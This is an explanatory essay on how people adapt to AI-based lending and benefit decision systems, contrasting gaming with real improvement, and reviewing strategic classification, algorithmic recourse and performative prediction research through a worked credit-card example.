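# Recourse and Gaming: When People May Adapt to AI Decision Systems, and Which Systems Reward Real Improvement

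## What it means to adapt to an AI decision system

Banks, employers and public agencies use AI systems to decide or help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. Most of these systems are predictive models. A developer fits the model to records of past cases, and the model then turns facts about a new person into a score, such as the chance that a borrower will repay or that a candidate will do well in the job. If the score is above a threshold, the person gets the loan or the interview.

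People find out roughly what raises their score in an AI decision system, and they change those things before they apply or reapply. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a survey of research on the subject, gives the example of college applicants who want a better class rank. Some study more, and others switch to a school where they will rank higher. Both can raise their rank, but only studying makes them better students. Computer scientists and lawyers disagree about when such adaptation is acceptable and what the builders of these systems should do about it.

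### A loan applicant with two options

Suppose a lender turns down a woman who owes $3,000 on her only credit card, which has a $5,000 limit. The lender's model looks at what applicants owe as a share of their total card limit. Hers is 60%, and she would need 30% or less to get the loan. She could pay off $2,000, which would lower her share to 20%. Or she could open two more cards with the same limit and never use them, which would cost her much less and also lower her share to 20%, since she would owe $3,000 out of $15,000. The model would give her the same score either way, but the difference matters to the lender. Paying off $2,000 would make her more likely to keep up with a new loan, while opening unused cards would do nothing for her ability to pay.

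The woman is the *decision subject*, a person about whom an AI system makes or informs a decision. The lender cares about whether she will repay, which is the *target*, and the score is only a prediction of it. Her debt is a *causal feature*, an input that influences the target. The number of cards she holds and their total limit are *proxy features*, inputs that predict the target without influencing it. Past borrowers with high limits may well have repaid more reliably, since banks tend to give high limits to customers who already pay on time. Paying down the debt is *improvement*, an action that raises the target and usually the score with it. Opening the cards is *gaming*, an action that raises her predicted score without raising the target.

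Gaming does not have to involve lying. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as the use of methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules" but give an unintended advantage. Its example is a school that admits children partly on the number of books at home, because that number is correlated with success at school. Parents who learn this can buy an attic full of books that nobody will read.

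Whether an adaptation counts as improvement or gaming depends on how it affects the target, not just on which feature it changes, and that effect can be hard to know. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) gives the example of a software company that scores job applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects. An applicant who contributes more is improving if contributing makes people better engineers, but may just be padding their record if contributions only result from skill. The company's past records could look much the same in either case. The paper also shows that a model that uses only proxy features can still reward improvement, as long as the easiest way to change the proxy is to change its cause. For instance, the easiest way for a candidate to build a longer list of contributions might be to become a better programmer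 first.

People cannot change some features, such as age. Chen, Wang and Liu (2020), in *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation*, call these immutable. Among the features people can change, they call causal ones "improvable" and proxies "manipulable". When the effect of changing a feature is unknown, they treat it as manipulable. They point out that a manipulable feature may still be useful for prediction, since the harm to the lender comes from people changing it.

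Real credit scores are more complicated than the loan example. The example holds up well for debt. myFICO, the consumer site of the company behind the most widely used US credit score, says amounts owed make up 30% of the score and that debt predicts repayment because it affects people's ability to pay their monthly bills. Cards are less clear-cut. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warns that people who close cards while their balance stays the same will be using a larger share of their limit, which could lower their scores. Opening a card could raise scores by reducing that share. But applying for a card usually causes a small dip, a new account lowers the average age of a person's accounts, and myFICO cautions that unnecessary accounts can backfire when someone needs a large loan. Spare credit may also tempt people to borrow more, in which case the target gets worse. Researchers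 mostly ignore these complications and, like Podimata, treat opening extra cards simply as gaming.

### How people find out what a model rewards

To adapt to a model, people need some idea of how it treats them. They seldom know the full decision rule, as Podimata notes, but they can learn parts of it in several ways. *Query access* is any means of learning how a system would treat a given input.

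The most familiar explanation is the reason given with a refusal. In the United States, lenders that refuse credit must give applicants the specific reasons or tell them that they have a right to ask for them. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this rule, says that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant would not see its link to creditworthiness. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short. The rule sets no number of reasons, though the CFPB doubts that more than four would help.

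So the woman with the $3,000 debt might get a letter that gives the reason as "proportion of balances to credit limits". She would know which input hurt her, but not the 30% cut-off, how far she was from it, or whether opening new cards would work as well as paying down the debt. The reasons listed also need not be the factors she could most easily change. One method the Bureau accepts is to choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who passed or only just passed.

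In 2022 the Bureau issued guidance on how the duty to give reasons applies when a complex algorithm makes the decision, and it later issued guidance on the proper use of its sample forms. It withdrew both in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in a Federal Register notice (2025). The notice covered only guidance and did not change the rule itself.

Researchers have proposed a more informative notice, the *counterfactual explanation*, which states the smallest change to a person's inputs that would have changed the decision. The woman's might read, "If you had owed $1,500 or less, you would have got the loan." This gives her a number to aim at, but it leaves out the other routes to approval, and she cannot tell from it whether the change would make her more likely to repay.

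Credit score simulators let people estimate the effect of a change before they make it. According to *How Does a Credit Score Simulator Work?*, a guide from the credit bureau Experian, users can see roughly how their score would move if they missed a payment, paid down a card, opened a new account or received a higher credit limit. The simulators cannot give the exact change in points. They also cannot predict whether a lender would approve the user, partly because they ignore income, employment and assets, and typically cover only one score when most people have dozens. In February 2026, FICO launched a simulator for several of the score versions that US mortgage lenders use most, which lets its subscribers test the effect of paying down balances or applying for new credit (FICO, 2026).

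A simulator of this kind is equally useful for improvement and for gaming. The woman can enter a $2,000 payment, then a new card, and see which adds more points. She can't tell from the points whether either would make her a safer borrower.

She could also apply again, which would get her the lender's actual decision, something no simulator offers. But that decision is only a yes or a no, perhaps with a few reasons, and if she has changed several things since her last application, she cannot tell which of them mattered. Each application can also leave a record on her credit file, and several records do more damage than one. Experian's *What Is Credit Card Churning?* explains that a record stays there for two years even if the lender says no. Some lenders offer a less damaging option called prequalification, in which she asks what she might qualify for before she applies. If the lender looks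 at her details and tells her that it would turn her down, US rules treat the request as an application and she is entitled to the reasons.

Finally, people learn from each other. A cousin with two cards and a similar salary got the loan, but a colleague did not. Such comparisons are free, and a lender can do little to prevent them. Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is not a robust defence against gaming because outsiders can often work out a rule from the decisions it produces. But what people learn this way is rough, because the cousin's file differs from the woman's in ways neither can see, and people who know few successful borrowers have little to go on. Their guesses also matter to the lender. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) analyses a decision-maker who keeps the rule secret but assumes that people will respond as if they knew it. Small gaps between the real rule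 and people's estimate of it can be enough to make this approach fail completely.

### Three fields that study the problem

*Strategic classification* is the study of how to keep classifiers (models that sort people into groups such as "accept" and "reject") accurate when people change their inputs, at a cost, to get a better decision. Hardt and colleagues introduced the problem as a game in which the decision-maker publishes a rule and each person answers with a *best response*, the change of inputs that gives the most benefit net of its cost. They assume that people know the rule, that the decision-maker knows what each change costs them, and that nobody's true quality changes. The last assumption suits the example of the unread books but fits the loan badly, because it would count the woman who has paid off $2,000 as no better a risk than before. Later researchers, whose work Podimata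 surveys separately, drop this assumption and study how to encourage improvement.

*Algorithmic recourse* is a person's ability to reverse an unfavourable automated decision through actions open to her. The term also covers the advice that tells her how. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) examines whether a given model leaves each person any such action, and how hard the easiest one would be. It proposes that lenders add to refusal notices a list of exact changes that would lead to approval. In its made-up example, an applicant with five credit cards could get approved by reducing them to three, cutting a debt of $3,250 to $1,000, or opening both a savings account and a retirement account. The model in this example counts extra cards against the applicant, so the same advice might not work with another model. The approach assumes that the model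 stays fixed while the person acts on the advice. It also considers only whether the decision would change, so an applicant could get approved by opening two empty accounts, though it is hard to see why that would make her more likely to repay.

The third field, *performative prediction*, looks at the whole population and studies predictions that change the data they are meant to predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a bank that judges an applicant risky and so charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. The prediction helps bring about its own outcome even though she has not adapted to anything. Predictions can also make themselves wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, mention traffic forecasts that send drivers onto a quiet road until it becomes busy. They trace the worry to the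 economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts would change the economy they described.

Researchers in this field study how a model performs on the population that its own use has produced, and whether retraining ever settles on a model that no longer needs replacing. The basic framework assumes that the population's response depends only on the model now in use, so the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before. That assumption does not easily fit people who remember earlier models, or who still hold cards they opened to score better under one, and researchers have since built versions that allow for history. The framework is broad enough to include the other two fields. Perdomo and colleagues treat strategic classification as a special case, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a recent survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste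 and colleagues (2026), does the same for recourse. Because it is so broad, the basic framework does not distinguish gaming from improvement. The data shift whether thousands of applicants open cards or thousands pay off debts.

### Four views and where they part

There are four broad views on when adaptation is acceptable. One is that adaptation is manipulation, which the decision-maker should anticipate and design against. Another is that people are owed a way to change decisions about them, so a lender that leaves a refused applicant with no route to approval has wronged her. Others hold that adaptation is acceptable only when it is real improvement, and that a good system rewards paying down debt but not opening credit cards. Some argue that gaming itself is sometimes justified, such as when the rule is bad or unfair.

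Part of this disagreement is about values, but much of it depends on factual questions. Does letting people see or query a model lead them to game it? If it mostly leads them to pay down debt, the case for secrecy is much weaker. Can a developer build a model that rewards improvement, given how hard it is to know which features are causal? Does advice that works for one borrower still work once thousands have followed it and the lender has retrained the model? There is also the practical question of how to test a particular lender's system to find out which of the woman's two options it rewards.

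## The view that adaptation is manipulation to be anticipated

One applicant who opens two credit cards and leaves them unused does a lender little harm. But if thousands do it, the share of their credit limits that applicants owe will predict repayment much less well. People who see adaptation as manipulation therefore think a lender should expect applicants to raise their scores in the easiest way they can, and design its model accordingly. Podimata calls this the robustness perspective, because the aim is a model that stays accurate after people have responded to it.

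### Why a score that is cheap to move loses its value

The best-known version of the argument comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, quote his warning that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. In lending, the pattern is the link between card balances and repayment in past records. Few of those past borrowers had a reason to open a card just to look better, but applicants do once the lender uses the link to decide who gets a loan.

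Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), made a similar argument about the statistical models that economists used to compare government policies. These models were fitted to the choices people made under past policies. People choose differently when the policy changes, so the models cannot show what a new policy will do. The models of the time implied that a country could keep unemployment down for good by accepting more inflation. Lucas argued that the benefit would disappear if inflation stayed high, because people would come to expect it. The same models made good short-term forecasts, so their accuracy did not reveal the problem. A credit model could mislead a lender in the same way if it predicted well for past borrowers but failed on applicants who knew what it rewarded.

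Gaming hurts other applicants as well as the lender. A lender that can't tell reliable applicants from unreliable ones will have to refuse more people or charge everyone more, including those who never gamed anything. Public programmes have the same problem. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, cite research on Colombia, where local officials learned the formula that decided who could get social benefits. The manipulation that followed was worth about 7% of the national health and social security budget, and there were stories of people hiding their belongings and borrowing children. When the budget is fixed, money that goes to families who only look poor leaves less for poor families.

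A score can be easy to raise and still be informative. If every applicant adds the same 40 points, the ranking stays the same. If the best borrowers find it easiest to add points, the score may even become more informative. Frankel and Kartik show that a score loses information when differences in people's ability to game it have little to do with what the lender wants to know. Suppose a careless borrower who would score 590 spends his evenings on credit forums and adds 40 points, while a careful borrower at 610 adds only 10. He now has 630 and she has 620. The score now mixes reliability with skill at raising scores, and the lender can't separate them. This is the strongest form of the argument, since people plainly differ in how much they know about scoring and how much time they can give it.

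### A game between the lender and its applicants

Hardt and colleagues turned the problem into a game with two players, whom they call Jury and Contestant. With a lender as Jury and its applicants as Contestant, it goes like this:

1. The lender knows which applicants are truly good risks, how common each kind of applicant is, and what it costs a person to change each input. It publishes a rule for who gets a loan.
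2. Each applicant sees the rule and decides whether to change anything. Acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as −1, so getting accepted is worth 2. An applicant who would otherwise be turned down finds the cheapest change that leads to acceptance, and makes it if it costs less than 2.
3. The lender applies its rule to the changed inputs. Its payoff is the share of decisions that match what people deserved on their original inputs.

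For each rule it might publish, the lender predicts how applicants would respond, then picks the rule that would make the fewest mistakes after that response. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other reacts to it. The lender must keep its rule even if it would prefer a different one after seeing the applications.

The lender can predict what people will do because it has told them the rule, so nothing here requires secrecy. Lucas concluded much the same about governments, which he thought would have to take citizens "into their confidence" to forecast how citizens would respond.

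### Raising the bar

Suppose that people who score 600 or more usually repay their loans and people who score below 600 usually don't. Every applicant will raise their score by up to 40 points if that gets them a loan, but the extra points don't make them more likely to repay. If the lender requires a score of 600, everyone who starts at 560 or above will reach it. The lender will then make loans to people who started between 560 and 599 and probably won't repay.

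A lender that anticipates this can raise the cutoff to 640. Only people who start at 600 or more can reach it by gaining 40 points or less, so the lender accepts exactly the people it would have accepted if nobody had gamed.

| Starting score | Bar at 600 | Bar at 640 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 560 | No loan, no cost | No loan, no cost |
| 560 to 599 | Moves to 600 and gets the loan, at a cost of 1 to 40 | No loan, no cost |
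| 600 to 639 | Gets the loan for free | Moves to 640 and gets the loan, at a cost of 1 to 40 |
| 640 or more | Gets the loan for free | Gets the loan for free |

This assumes that a person who would only break even still makes the move. Hardt and colleagues assume that such a person doesn't, and under that assumption the lender would set the bar at 639.

The lender's decisions are now perfect, but some good applicants must spend effort to be accepted. Imagine one applicant at each score from 500 to 699. With the bar at 600, the 40 people from 560 to 599 spend 820 points of effort between them. With the bar at 640, the 40 people from 600 to 639 spend the same 820, and none of them becomes a better borrower. The person who starts at 600 spends 40 points to get a loan worth 40, so she is no better off than if the lender had turned her down. Researchers call the effort that qualified people must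 spend to be accepted the *social burden*, and *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) finds that it can be heavier for disadvantaged groups.

The lender also loses information, because everyone who started between 600 and 640 now has a score of exactly 640. That does not matter for approving or rejecting a loan, but a lender that also sets interest rates by score could no longer tell these people apart.

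Hardt and colleagues show that the same approach works with many inputs, as long as the cost of a change is just the difference in price between where a person ends up and where they started. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. In the simplest case, each input has a fixed price per unit and people can lower it for free. The lender then can't separate two applicants whose inputs add up to the same total price, because each can afford to reach whatever the other can. It can only rank people by that total and choose a cut-off by testing different ones on past cases. Each input therefore counts in proportion to how expensive it is to fake, however well it predicts repayment. Books are cheap, so the number at home would count for very little.

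Hardt and colleagues prove that, with some other kinds of costs, no efficient method can always get close to the best rule unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) keeps their definition of the game but also studies rules that are only locally optimal, because the best rule can be too hard to find.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from the Brazilian site Apontador, half of them spam. They guessed how much spammers would lose by changing different features of a review. Removing a link loses them a lot, since the message may then be useless, while changing the number of words loses them almost nothing. Even when the algorithm was given deliberately wrong estimates of these losses, it beat a standard classifier, including when there was only a little gaming. But they calculated how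 spammers would respond rather than observing any, so the test shows that the method tolerates wrong estimates but provides little evidence about whether real spammers behave as the game assumes.

### How people respond to a score with no threshold

Often a slightly better score brings a slightly better outcome, such as a higher credit limit, with no single cutoff. Björkegren and colleagues model this with a linear score, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. They assume quadratic costs, so the first small change to an input takes almost no effort and each further change takes more than the last.

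A person's best response is then

x* = x + C⁻¹β

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the list of the person's inputs as they would be if nothing depended on them.
- x* is the same list after the person has responded to the score.
- β is the list of weights, one for each input.
- C is a table (a matrix) of costs. The entries on its diagonal show how hard it is to change each input by itself, and the others show whether changing one input makes it easier or harder to change another.
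- C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. Its entries are large where changes are cheap.

The benefit of the score is β₀ + β·x*, where β₀ is a constant that everyone gets, and the cost of moving from x to x* is ½(x* − x)·C(x* − x). The person should keep changing their inputs until one more small change would add as much cost as benefit. That happens when β = C(x* − x), and solving for x* gives the formula.

A lender's score might have two inputs, each with a weight of 2. The number of cards a person holds has a cost parameter of 1, and their savings have a cost parameter of 4. The person raises the first by 2 ÷ 1 = 2 units and the second by 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. Their score rises by 2 × 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 5 points, and the effort costs them 2.5. With quadratic costs, the cost of the effort is always half the gain. If the lender doubled both weights, people would change each input by twice as much, and their scores would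 rise by four times as much.

A person's starting point makes no difference here, whereas in the threshold example only people near the bar had a reason to act. If everyone faces the same costs, every score rises by the same amount, and the lender can subtract that amount and predict as well as before, though people have wasted effort. Björkegren and colleagues give each person a gaming ability, γ, and divide the costs by it. Someone with a γ of 10 moves ten times as far as someone with a γ of 1, so the lender can no longer correct everyone's score by subtracting the same number.

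The lender chooses the weights that minimise the average squared gap between the right decision, y, and people's scores after they respond, β₀ + β·(x + C⁻¹β). The weights β appear twice because they determine both how much each input counts towards the score and how far people change their inputs. Ordinary regression, the standard way to fit a linear score, leaves out the second effect.

Björkegren and colleagues show how much gaming can matter in a simulation they designed to make the usual methods fail. The first of its three inputs is by far the best predictor, but it is also the easiest to change, and people who start with more of it are ten times better at gaming. Ordinary regression has an average squared error of 0.27 if nobody responds and 3,961 if people do. Many companies deal with gaming by retraining the model on new data, which works slowly in the simulation. The error is 626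 after one round, 8.4 after two and 2.0 after a thousand. If the company uses only the latest data each time, the model alternates between two kinds of rule and never settles. The method that anticipates the response has an error of 1.9 from the start, because it cuts the weight on the first input from about 3 to 0.5. But its error would be 9.2 if nobody gamed, so a lender that prepares for gaming that doesn't happen makes less accurate predictions. In a field experiment with phone users in Kenya, the same method predicted better than standard ones.

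Retraining can lead to a rule that no longer changes, but Frankel and Kartik show that this rule is not the most accurate one. In their illustration, a lender that ignores gaming starts with a weight of 1 on the score. After rounds of gaming and retraining, it settles at 0.7, the weight that best fits the data it then receives. Its predictions would be more accurate if it committed to about 0.6, even though 0.75 would then fit the data best, because the lower weight reduces gaming and makes the score more informative.

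The gain from this last step can be small. Suppose that gaming ability is unrelated to true quality and the lender corrects for the average rise in scores. With a weight of 1, the lender's squared error would be about 87% of its error with no data. It would be 30% with a weight of 0.7 and 27% with a weight of 0.6, so most of the benefit comes from taking gaming into account. A lender with competitors may not be able to take the last step. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that deliberately underuses credit data puts itself at a disadvantage, so they expect competing banks to end up at the settled weight unless a government steps in.

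### What happens when the assumptions fail

The example keeps the main assumptions of Hardt and colleagues' game, and the raised bar may stop working when any of them fails.

*The rule is known.* Suppose the lender secretly raises the bar from 600 to 640. Applicants with scores from 600 to 639 do nothing because they think they already qualify, and the lender rejects them all, though they are good borrowers. Applicants from 560 to 599 raise their scores to 600 and are still rejected. Whether the lender would do better to keep the rule secret and plan for less gaming depends on how much people would actually game a public one.

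*The costs are known.* If a loan is worth only 30 points of effort, a bar of 640 shuts out good borrowers who start at 600 to 609. If it is worth 50, bad borrowers who start at 590 to 599 get in. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, list known costs among the strong assumptions that have kept these methods out of wide use. They suggest that the lender consider a range of plausible costs and choose the model that does best in the worst case. They also note that a bank that issues credit cards has some control over the costs because it can make cards harder to get.

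*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) describes a decision-maker that doesn't know people's original inputs or how hard it is for them to change those inputs. It learns by trying one rule after another and observing how people respond. Its average error gets close to that of the best single rule it could have used from the start, but it has to make real decisions about people while it learns.

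It is unclear how much damage a wrong estimate of the costs does. In the simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, a lender that thought changes were twice as costly as they were, and ignored links between inputs, had an error of 10.8. That compares with 1.9 when it had the right costs, but is still far below 3,961. Podimata, however, describes a later proof that a method built on one fixed estimate of the costs has no useful general guarantee unless the estimate is exactly right.

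*Everyone responds in the same way.* Suppose that half of the 200 applicants, spread evenly over the scores, never game. A bar of 600 lets in 20 bad borrowers, and a bar of 640 turns away 20 good borrowers who did not know how to raise their scores or did not care to. For any bar in between, the two kinds of mistake still add up to 20. This is the information loss that Frankel and Kartik describe, and no choice of bar removes it. People may also want different things. Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, mention Covid-19 testing early in the pandemic, when some low-paid workers without sick leave preferred not to qualify for a test for fear of losing income.

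The standard model assumes that people respond perfectly to the rule. If they did, the lender with its bar at 640 would see a crowd of applicants at exactly 640 and nobody from 600 to 639. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, say that real data often show no such jumps, and that conclusions drawn from the standard model are fragile if even a few people are not perfectly strategic. They propose a model in which people respond to a slightly blurred version of the rule, and show that the best rule under it creates a lower social burden than the best rule under the standard model. Part of the harm the raised bar does to good applicants may therefore come from assuming that everyone games perfectly.

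*The target does not change.* Sundaram and colleagues state this assumption outright, and Björkegren and colleagues say that their model does not cover a student who "games" a test by studying. If applicants raise their scores from 560 to 600 by paying off debt, they may become as reliable as people who started at 600. A bar of 600 would then bring the lender 40 more good customers. In Hardt and colleagues' game, all 40 loans would count as mistakes. If the lender raised its bar to 640 to prevent gaming, these people would have no reason to pay off their debts, and the lender would lose them as customers even though they had not been gaming the score.

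## The view that people are owed a way to change the decision

A lender that plans for gaming treats the woman with the $3,000 card debt as a possible source of error. Defenders of recourse start from what happens to her after the refusal. Her other plans may depend on what she wanted the loan for, and she can't go ahead with them if nobody can tell her how to get it. Defenders of recourse conclude that whoever refuses her owes her a way to change the decision.

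### Why people need to be able to reverse a decision

*The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020) describes someone who needs a loan to buy a car, a car to get to a well-paid job, and the job to support a family. Being refused the loan disrupts every later step. People make long chains of plans like this, which only make sense if they can expect to understand what banks and agencies do and to get an unfavorable decision changed.

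The paper takes an idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that some goods matter because they would survive a change of circumstances. A friend, for example, favours you today and would still do so if it became inconvenient. Recourse is a good of this kind. It means knowing that you could get a bad decision reversed, which helps even people who are never refused anything, because they can start a risky plan with less fear. Recourse matters most to people with little to fall back on. The paper cites a survey in which only 41% of American adults could have covered an unexpected $500 cost from their existing finances.

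Readers who don't judge actions by their results can reach the same conclusion from Kant. If human dignity rests on people's ability to choose goals and direct their own lives, a system that refuses them without telling them what would change the decision fails to respect that dignity.

Recourse in this broad sense covers both explaining what the woman needs to change about her finances, if the lender's facts are right, and correcting the record if they are wrong. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano call the second appeal. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what happens without appeal. From 2016 the government used an algorithm to detect welfare fraud, and according to Alfano's later summary of the argument, *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (2023), it led to nearly half a million false accusations. The algorithm assumed that people earned their income evenly across the year, so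 it wrongly accused many people with seasonal work, who struggled to get a human to listen. The 2020 paper suggests that a refusal notice should list the changes that would lead to approval and include a contact for anyone who already meets the requirements.

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different interest, which she calls informed self-advocacy. Her opening example is Josef K., the man in Kafka's *The Trial* whom officials arrest and execute without ever naming the charge. He could neither have obeyed rules he did not know nor contested the verdict. She sees a similar problem in Washington, D.C., which used a proprietary model to identify poorly performing teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why.

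Vredenburgh argues that institutions people cannot avoid, including those that control access to important goods such as credit, are legitimate and fair only if people can engage in informed self-advocacy. This means that people have a say in the rules, can hold decision-makers to account for mistakes, and know the rules well enough to act on them.

Explanations may not be worth providing, since a simple one may be useless and a detailed one may be expensive to produce and hard to follow. Vredenburgh answers that decision-makers need only describe their rules in general terms, as long as people also have free experts to help them, as caseworkers help welfare claimants. She thinks the duty varies with the stakes, so a lender owes more to each person it refuses than an employer owes to each rejected applicant. Another philosophy article, *No right to an explanation*, argues instead that in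 most cases people have no such right.

Neither argument implies that everyone must eventually be accepted. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano give the example of a would-be pilot with poor eyesight who could qualify only by having risky surgery. If he is advised to have it, he may blame himself for declining. They would limit the burden that a system's recommendations can impose, and tell anyone whose only options exceed that limit that changing the decision is probably not worth the effort. A high proportion of such cases would suggest that the system itself needs reform.

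### When the system has invited the change

Suppose the lender tells the woman that she would have got the loan if she had used 30% or less of her card limit, and she opens two more cards. On this view it is hard to blame her, even though the action is still gaming in its effect. She told no lies, and the lender chose the input and gave the advice she followed. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) avoids the word "gaming" in such cases because people may follow a recommendation in good faith and be no more likely to repay.

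When a lender advises an applicant on how to get approved, it invites only the changes it recommends, not a false statement of income. The invitation is weaker when the advice comes from a credit forum or a paid coach, because neither can commit the lender to anything. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano say such advisers should at least warn people that the rules may change.

They trace the whole dispute between recourse and manipulation to the word "relevant". The number of cards is relevant to the model because changing it changes the decision. Whether it *should* change the decision is a separate question, which the lender settles when it builds the model. They therefore want panels of experts and affected people to check regularly how far a system's proxy features have drifted from the qualities that ought to count.

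Vredenburgh would also have the lender explain, alongside its rules, what generally causes people to repay, so that applicants work on those causes. She draws a comparison with universities that build recreational facilities to climb a ranking without benefiting their students. Her proposal can only be part of the answer, because an applicant who knows both the rule and the causes of repayment still knows that a new card is cheaper than a $2,000 payment.

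### Working out what to tell people

Researchers have turned the duty to provide a route into a calculation. Write x for the list of facts the model has about the woman, and f(x) for its decision, which is +1 for a loan and −1 for a refusal. The simplest approach is the counterfactual explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed as a way to explain decisions without disclosing how the model works. Their example tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that she would have got the loan with £45,000. In the general form that Fokkema and colleagues use, the explanation is

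x′ = the z that minimises c(x, z), among all z with f(z) = +1

Here z is any other set of facts she might have had, and c(x, z) measures how far z is from her actual facts, x. The calculation finds the closest z that the model would accept.

Wachter and colleagues wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change. They wanted decision-makers to provide the explanations for favourable decisions as well as refusals, even when a human had a part in the decision. They also pointed out that such an explanation describes only what the model does. If someone trusted Capricorns more than other people, it would be true that a January birthday would have helped an applicant, though birthdays have nothing to do with trustworthiness.

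A birthday is also no use as advice. Ustun and colleagues therefore search over actions the person could take:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

The action a is a list of changes to her inputs, and A(x) is the set of changes open to someone in her position. She can't change her age, she can gain a PhD but not lose one, and she can only have a whole number of credit cards. The method finds the easiest action that would get her approved. For a linear model, it can also prove that no such action exists, so the lender would know before refusing someone that they had no way to change the decision.

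Difficulty is hard to compare across inputs, since nobody can say how many dollars of debt equal one year of education. One of their measures uses percentiles. If the woman had to go from using a higher share of her limit than 80% of applicants to using a higher share than 45% of them, the difficulty of that change would be 0.35. The difficulty of a whole action is that of its largest single change.

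They applied this to the records of 30,000 credit card customers. They trained several versions of one model, each pushed to a different degree to use fewer inputs. All the versions were about equally accurate, but the median cost of recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39 as the push grew stronger, and some people lost every route to approval. A lender that looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the versions that left everyone a route. The problem came from an input that recorded whether a person had *ever* defaulted on a loan, which a lender could replace with one that recorded recent defaults. In another test they left everyone under 35 out of the training data, to imitate the way young people's short credit histories keep them out of such data. Among the young adults this model refused, the median cost of recourse was 0.66, compared with 0.14 under a model trained on all ages.

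All of this depends on the set A(x), which a programmer may get wrong. Ustun and colleagues treat debt as something people can reduce, but Venkatasubramanian and Alfano mention Americans whose student loans grow faster than they can pay them off. An undocumented immigrant may not be able to open the savings account that would win approval. Two changes may be possible separately but not together, such as working overtime to clear a debt and studying full time for a degree.

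The formula also adds the changes to x as if each input could move by itself. In practice, changing one often changes others. Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues (2021) developed causal recourse to take this into account:

minimise cost(A; x), subject to f(x_A) = +1 and A being feasible

A is now an action the person takes, and x_A is the full list of facts about her afterwards, including any knock-on effects. To calculate x_A, the lender needs a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each input depends on the others.

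Suppose another lender approves people whose income minus five times their card debt is at least $30,000. The woman earns $40,000 and owes $3,000, which gives $25,000, so the lender refuses her. A counterfactual explanation that changes only her income would raise it to $45,000. But if she earned more, she would also pay off some of her debt. Suppose each extra $1,000 of income leads people to owe $200 less, so that debt = u − 0.2 × income, where u stands for everything else that affects a person's debt. The calculation then has three steps.

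1. Find u from her present situation. Since 3,000 = u − 8,000, her u is 11,000.
2. Set her income to a new value and keep u the same, because the rest of her life has not changed.
3. Work out her new debt and apply the lender's rule. With an income of $42,500 she would owe $2,500, which gives exactly $30,000.

So she needs a rise of $2,500, half the amount the simpler method gave. Knock-on effects can also work against people. If a lender considers savings too, a woman who pays off her card from her savings may improve one input and worsen another.

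Causal recourse gives more accurate advice about how to get accepted, but only if the equations are right, and lenders rarely know the right ones. The advice is still about the lender's decision, so the woman could follow it exactly and be no more likely to repay.

### How advice can mislead

Ustun and colleagues acknowledge this problem. If a lender refuses someone who would probably default, then tells her how to get approved without becoming more able to pay, she may end up with a loan that ruins her. Such advice can also be odd. One of their own lists of changes, for a 28-year-old, includes going from 11 credit lines and loans to 12, and using 36.63% of the available credit instead of 35.89%. Ustun and colleagues suggest removing actions that are unlikely to help with repayment. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2023), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, go further and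 recommend only real improvement, because they see anything else as advice to fool the model.

Fokkema and colleagues found that even advice that makes people more reliable can lead to more wrong decisions. The advice that requires the least change takes people only as far as the cut-off, where the model's predictions are least certain. In their simplest example, the model refuses half of all people and gets about 10% of its decisions wrong. Everyone it refuses then follows the advice and becomes as reliable as the people who were already at the cut-off, who are as likely to be bad risks as good ones. Half of the newly accepted are therefore mistakes, and the overall error rate rises to 31%. If the advice got people accepted without making them more reliable, the error rate would be 50%.

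That count gives equal weight to refusing a good borrower and making a loan that goes bad, and it leaves out what the loan is worth to the person who gets it. Many of those people also became much better risks. But a lender that told them only to reach the line would be leading them into loans they had an even chance of not repaying. It could do better by advising them to go somewhat past the line.

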